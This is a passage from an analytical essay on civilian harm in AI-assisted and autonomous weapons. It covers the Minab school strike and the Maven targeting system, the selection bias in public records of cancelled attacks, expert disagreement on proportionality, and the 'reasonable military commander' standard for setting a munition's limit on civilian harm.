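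Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the mission's finding of "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a war crime, namely an indiscriminate attack. The mission faulted the attackers for not verifying the target thoroughly enough to find out that the building was a school, and called the failure "beyond mere negligence". It did not find that they knew it was a school. The civil society organisations it consulted thought that verification failures, including outdated intelligence, were the most likely explanation. A news explainer by Chennamkulath (2026), *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, similarly describes the basic problem as a military record that had not been updated after the site changed.

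The Pentagon has investigated the strike on the school but had not released its findings by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Press reports citing US officials say that outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI contributed to the strike. President Trump has said "I don't think it was us", according to *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by 95.5 WSB. The same story says the number of munitions that hit the school was still unknown.

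The US military uses an AI system called the Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and propose targets. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a person made the final decision. No report describes the strike as an autonomous weapon's decision.

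If these accounts are right, the failure at Minab was in the earlier assessment of the target. A missile flying to fixed coordinates can hit an invalid target if the record behind those coordinates is wrong or out of date, whether a person or a program approved the target. People who argue that soldiers may rely on earlier assessments need to say how recently an assessment must have been signed and how old the information behind it may be, because an officer can approve a target today based on a picture taken years ago.

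### What the published record leaves out

Outsiders seldom hear of a cancelled attack, because it kills no one and usually prompts no inquiry. These cases therefore don't show that people rarely cancel.

Selective publicity could greatly distort the apparent cancellation rate. In a hypothetical example, crews should cancel 100 attacks and do cancel 80. Journalists uncover 15 of the 20 failures, and the air force releases video of two of the cancellations. In the 17 publicly known cases, crews cancelled 12% of the time (2 ÷ 17), while the true rate is 80%.

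The figures for NATO's 1999 campaign also don't show how often pilots cancelled an attack after seeing civilians, or how often they should have. NATO aircraft flew 10,484 strike sorties and released 23,614 munitions. Human Rights Watch documented 90 incidents in which civilians died, and twelve of those incidents accounted for about two thirds of the roughly 500 deaths.

Failures are also incompletely recorded. NATO at first denied responsibility for the Kosovo convoy. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported in July that American commanders had held off for months on ordering a standard review of the intelligence behind the Minab strike. The known cases show that certain mistakes happen, and sometimes why, but they are not enough to calculate a human success rate. A claim that a munition already cancels more reliably than soldiers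 do therefore has no public figure for soldiers to compare it with.

An armed force could produce that number by showing crews recorded or simulated attacks, some with a late change at the target, and measuring how many they break off and how quickly. It could then test a munition's software on the same attacks. The results would be more useful than a collection of scandals, though crews who know they are being tested may be more alert than a tired crew in the eighth hour of a shift.

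### How far experts agree on what is excessive

Even a perfect log of cancelled attacks would not show whether crews cancelled the right ones. That depends on whether people agree about how much civilian harm is excessive, which researchers can test without wartime data.

*Unreliable protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, 2020) examined how reliably people apply the proportionality rule. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, the participants included 289 academic experts in law and in the philosophy of morality and war, from 11 countries, and 234 military officers from two countries, one of them the United States. Laypeople took part for comparison. The dilemmas concerned how many civilians an attacker may kill as a side effect of striking a lawful military target.

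The researchers judged reliability by whether experts' answers converged, whether the answers changed with factors that ought to matter, and how well they resisted biases. Experts and officers took the relevant factors into account well, but laypeople did not. The experts did not reach reasonable convergence on the number of civilians.

If experts respond to the relevant facts but give different numbers, they may be fairly good at judging which of two attacks is harder to justify but poor at agreeing on how much civilian harm is too much. Software might then learn from them how a judgement should change when the target becomes more important or the danger to civilians grows, but it could not learn the limit itself, because the experts give different ones.

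An earlier experiment had a similar result. Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, asked 331 lawyers and legal academics to judge the proportionality of targeted killings, meaning strikes on particular suspected terrorists. Their judgements also responded to relevant facts, but were strongly correlated with their ideological preferences. If a force chose its legal advisers from one political camp, they might agree because they share an ideology.

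Two years later, three members of the 2020 team published a philosophical follow-up, *In Bello Proportionality*. They argue that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance, and suggest approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which asks what kind of person the decision-maker should be. This approach is hard to turn into a test that a munition could apply, but it could guide the choice of the officer who sets the munition's limit.

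Survey answers may exaggerate how much people would disagree in practice. Experts who name different limits may still agree on the clear cases, as Zając expects. Real officers also have shared orders, legal advisers and sometimes a casualty cutoff set by their superiors. But the survey participants were not under fire, and fear or anger would be unlikely to bring their limits closer together.

The ICTY committee had expected such disagreement. It thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander were unlikely to assign the same relative values to military advantage and civilian harm, and that commanders with different training and experience would not always agree in close cases. It was confident only about extreme cases, such as that a refugee camp may not be bombed just because people there are knitting socks for soldiers, and that a strike on an ammunition dump should not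 be prohibited just because a farmer is ploughing nearby.

Because people disagree, there is no single human judgement for software to reproduce. This weakens the argument that software must fail because it cannot reproduce human judgement, but not the claim that a person must make the decision. Judges also disagree about criminal sentences, and few people conclude from this that judges are unnecessary. Language models given the same simulated crises also differ widely from one another.

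### Which human to compare a weapon with

The result depends on the standard of comparison, and the average soldier is a particularly poor standard for judging excessive harm. Suppose ten officers each state the most civilian deaths they would accept for destroying a radar, and their answers are 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10, 15 and 30. The mean is 7.2 but the median is 3.5, because a few high answers raise the mean.

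| Limit stored in the munition | Officers who would accept every strike within it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 3.5 (the median) | 5 |
| 7.2 (the mean) | 3 |
| 15 | 2 |

A munition set to the officers' mean limit would carry out some strikes that seven of the ten consider excessive. A limit of 1 would satisfy nine of them. A force that wants a higher limit needs to justify it with more than the fact that some officers would accept it.

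For invalid targets, average human performance at least makes sense as a standard, because soldiers and software can look at the same objects and their answers can be checked. But the standard may be low. The team in Kabul was experienced and well equipped, and a munition that only matched its performance would have fired at Ahmadi's car. Matching the average may also not be enough to meet the duty to verify targets.

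The best feasible performance is a better standard for factual questions, such as what an object is and who is standing near it. This standard applies to people as well as munitions, so a crew with software that can flag a child on the screen ought to switch it on.

Perhaps few crews have such software. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features that prevent such harm, so they do not get them. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". The Kabul attack fits that description and, on the reported facts, so does the Minab attack. In both cases, software that looked for signs that the target was civilian might have helped more than software that found targets faster.

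The best feasible performance is of little use as a standard for deciding how many civilian deaths destroying a radar can justify, because no measurement shows which answer is best. For that question, the committee proposed the judgement of the "reasonable military commander". This standard allows a range of answers rather than setting an average, and excludes those that no reasonable commander would give. It therefore suits a subject on which informed people differ.

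An obvious weakness is that commanders are judging other commanders, and a profession can be too generous to itself. The general in Wagner's story, who destroyed a compound with civilians inside, presumably thought the decision was reasonable. A court or weapons reviewers could reduce this problem by also asking lawyers and civilians from outside the armed forces, but the experiments suggest that including them would at first widen the range of answers.

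The reasonable-commander standard can be applied to the officer who set the munition's limit on civilian harm, so the munition can meet it without being able to judge harm as a commander would. The test is whether a reasonable commander who knew what that officer knew could have accepted that much harm for that target over the whole time the munition might fly. At Grdelica, the equivalent test is whether a reasonable commander who had just watched a bomb hit a passenger train would have ordered the second bomb.
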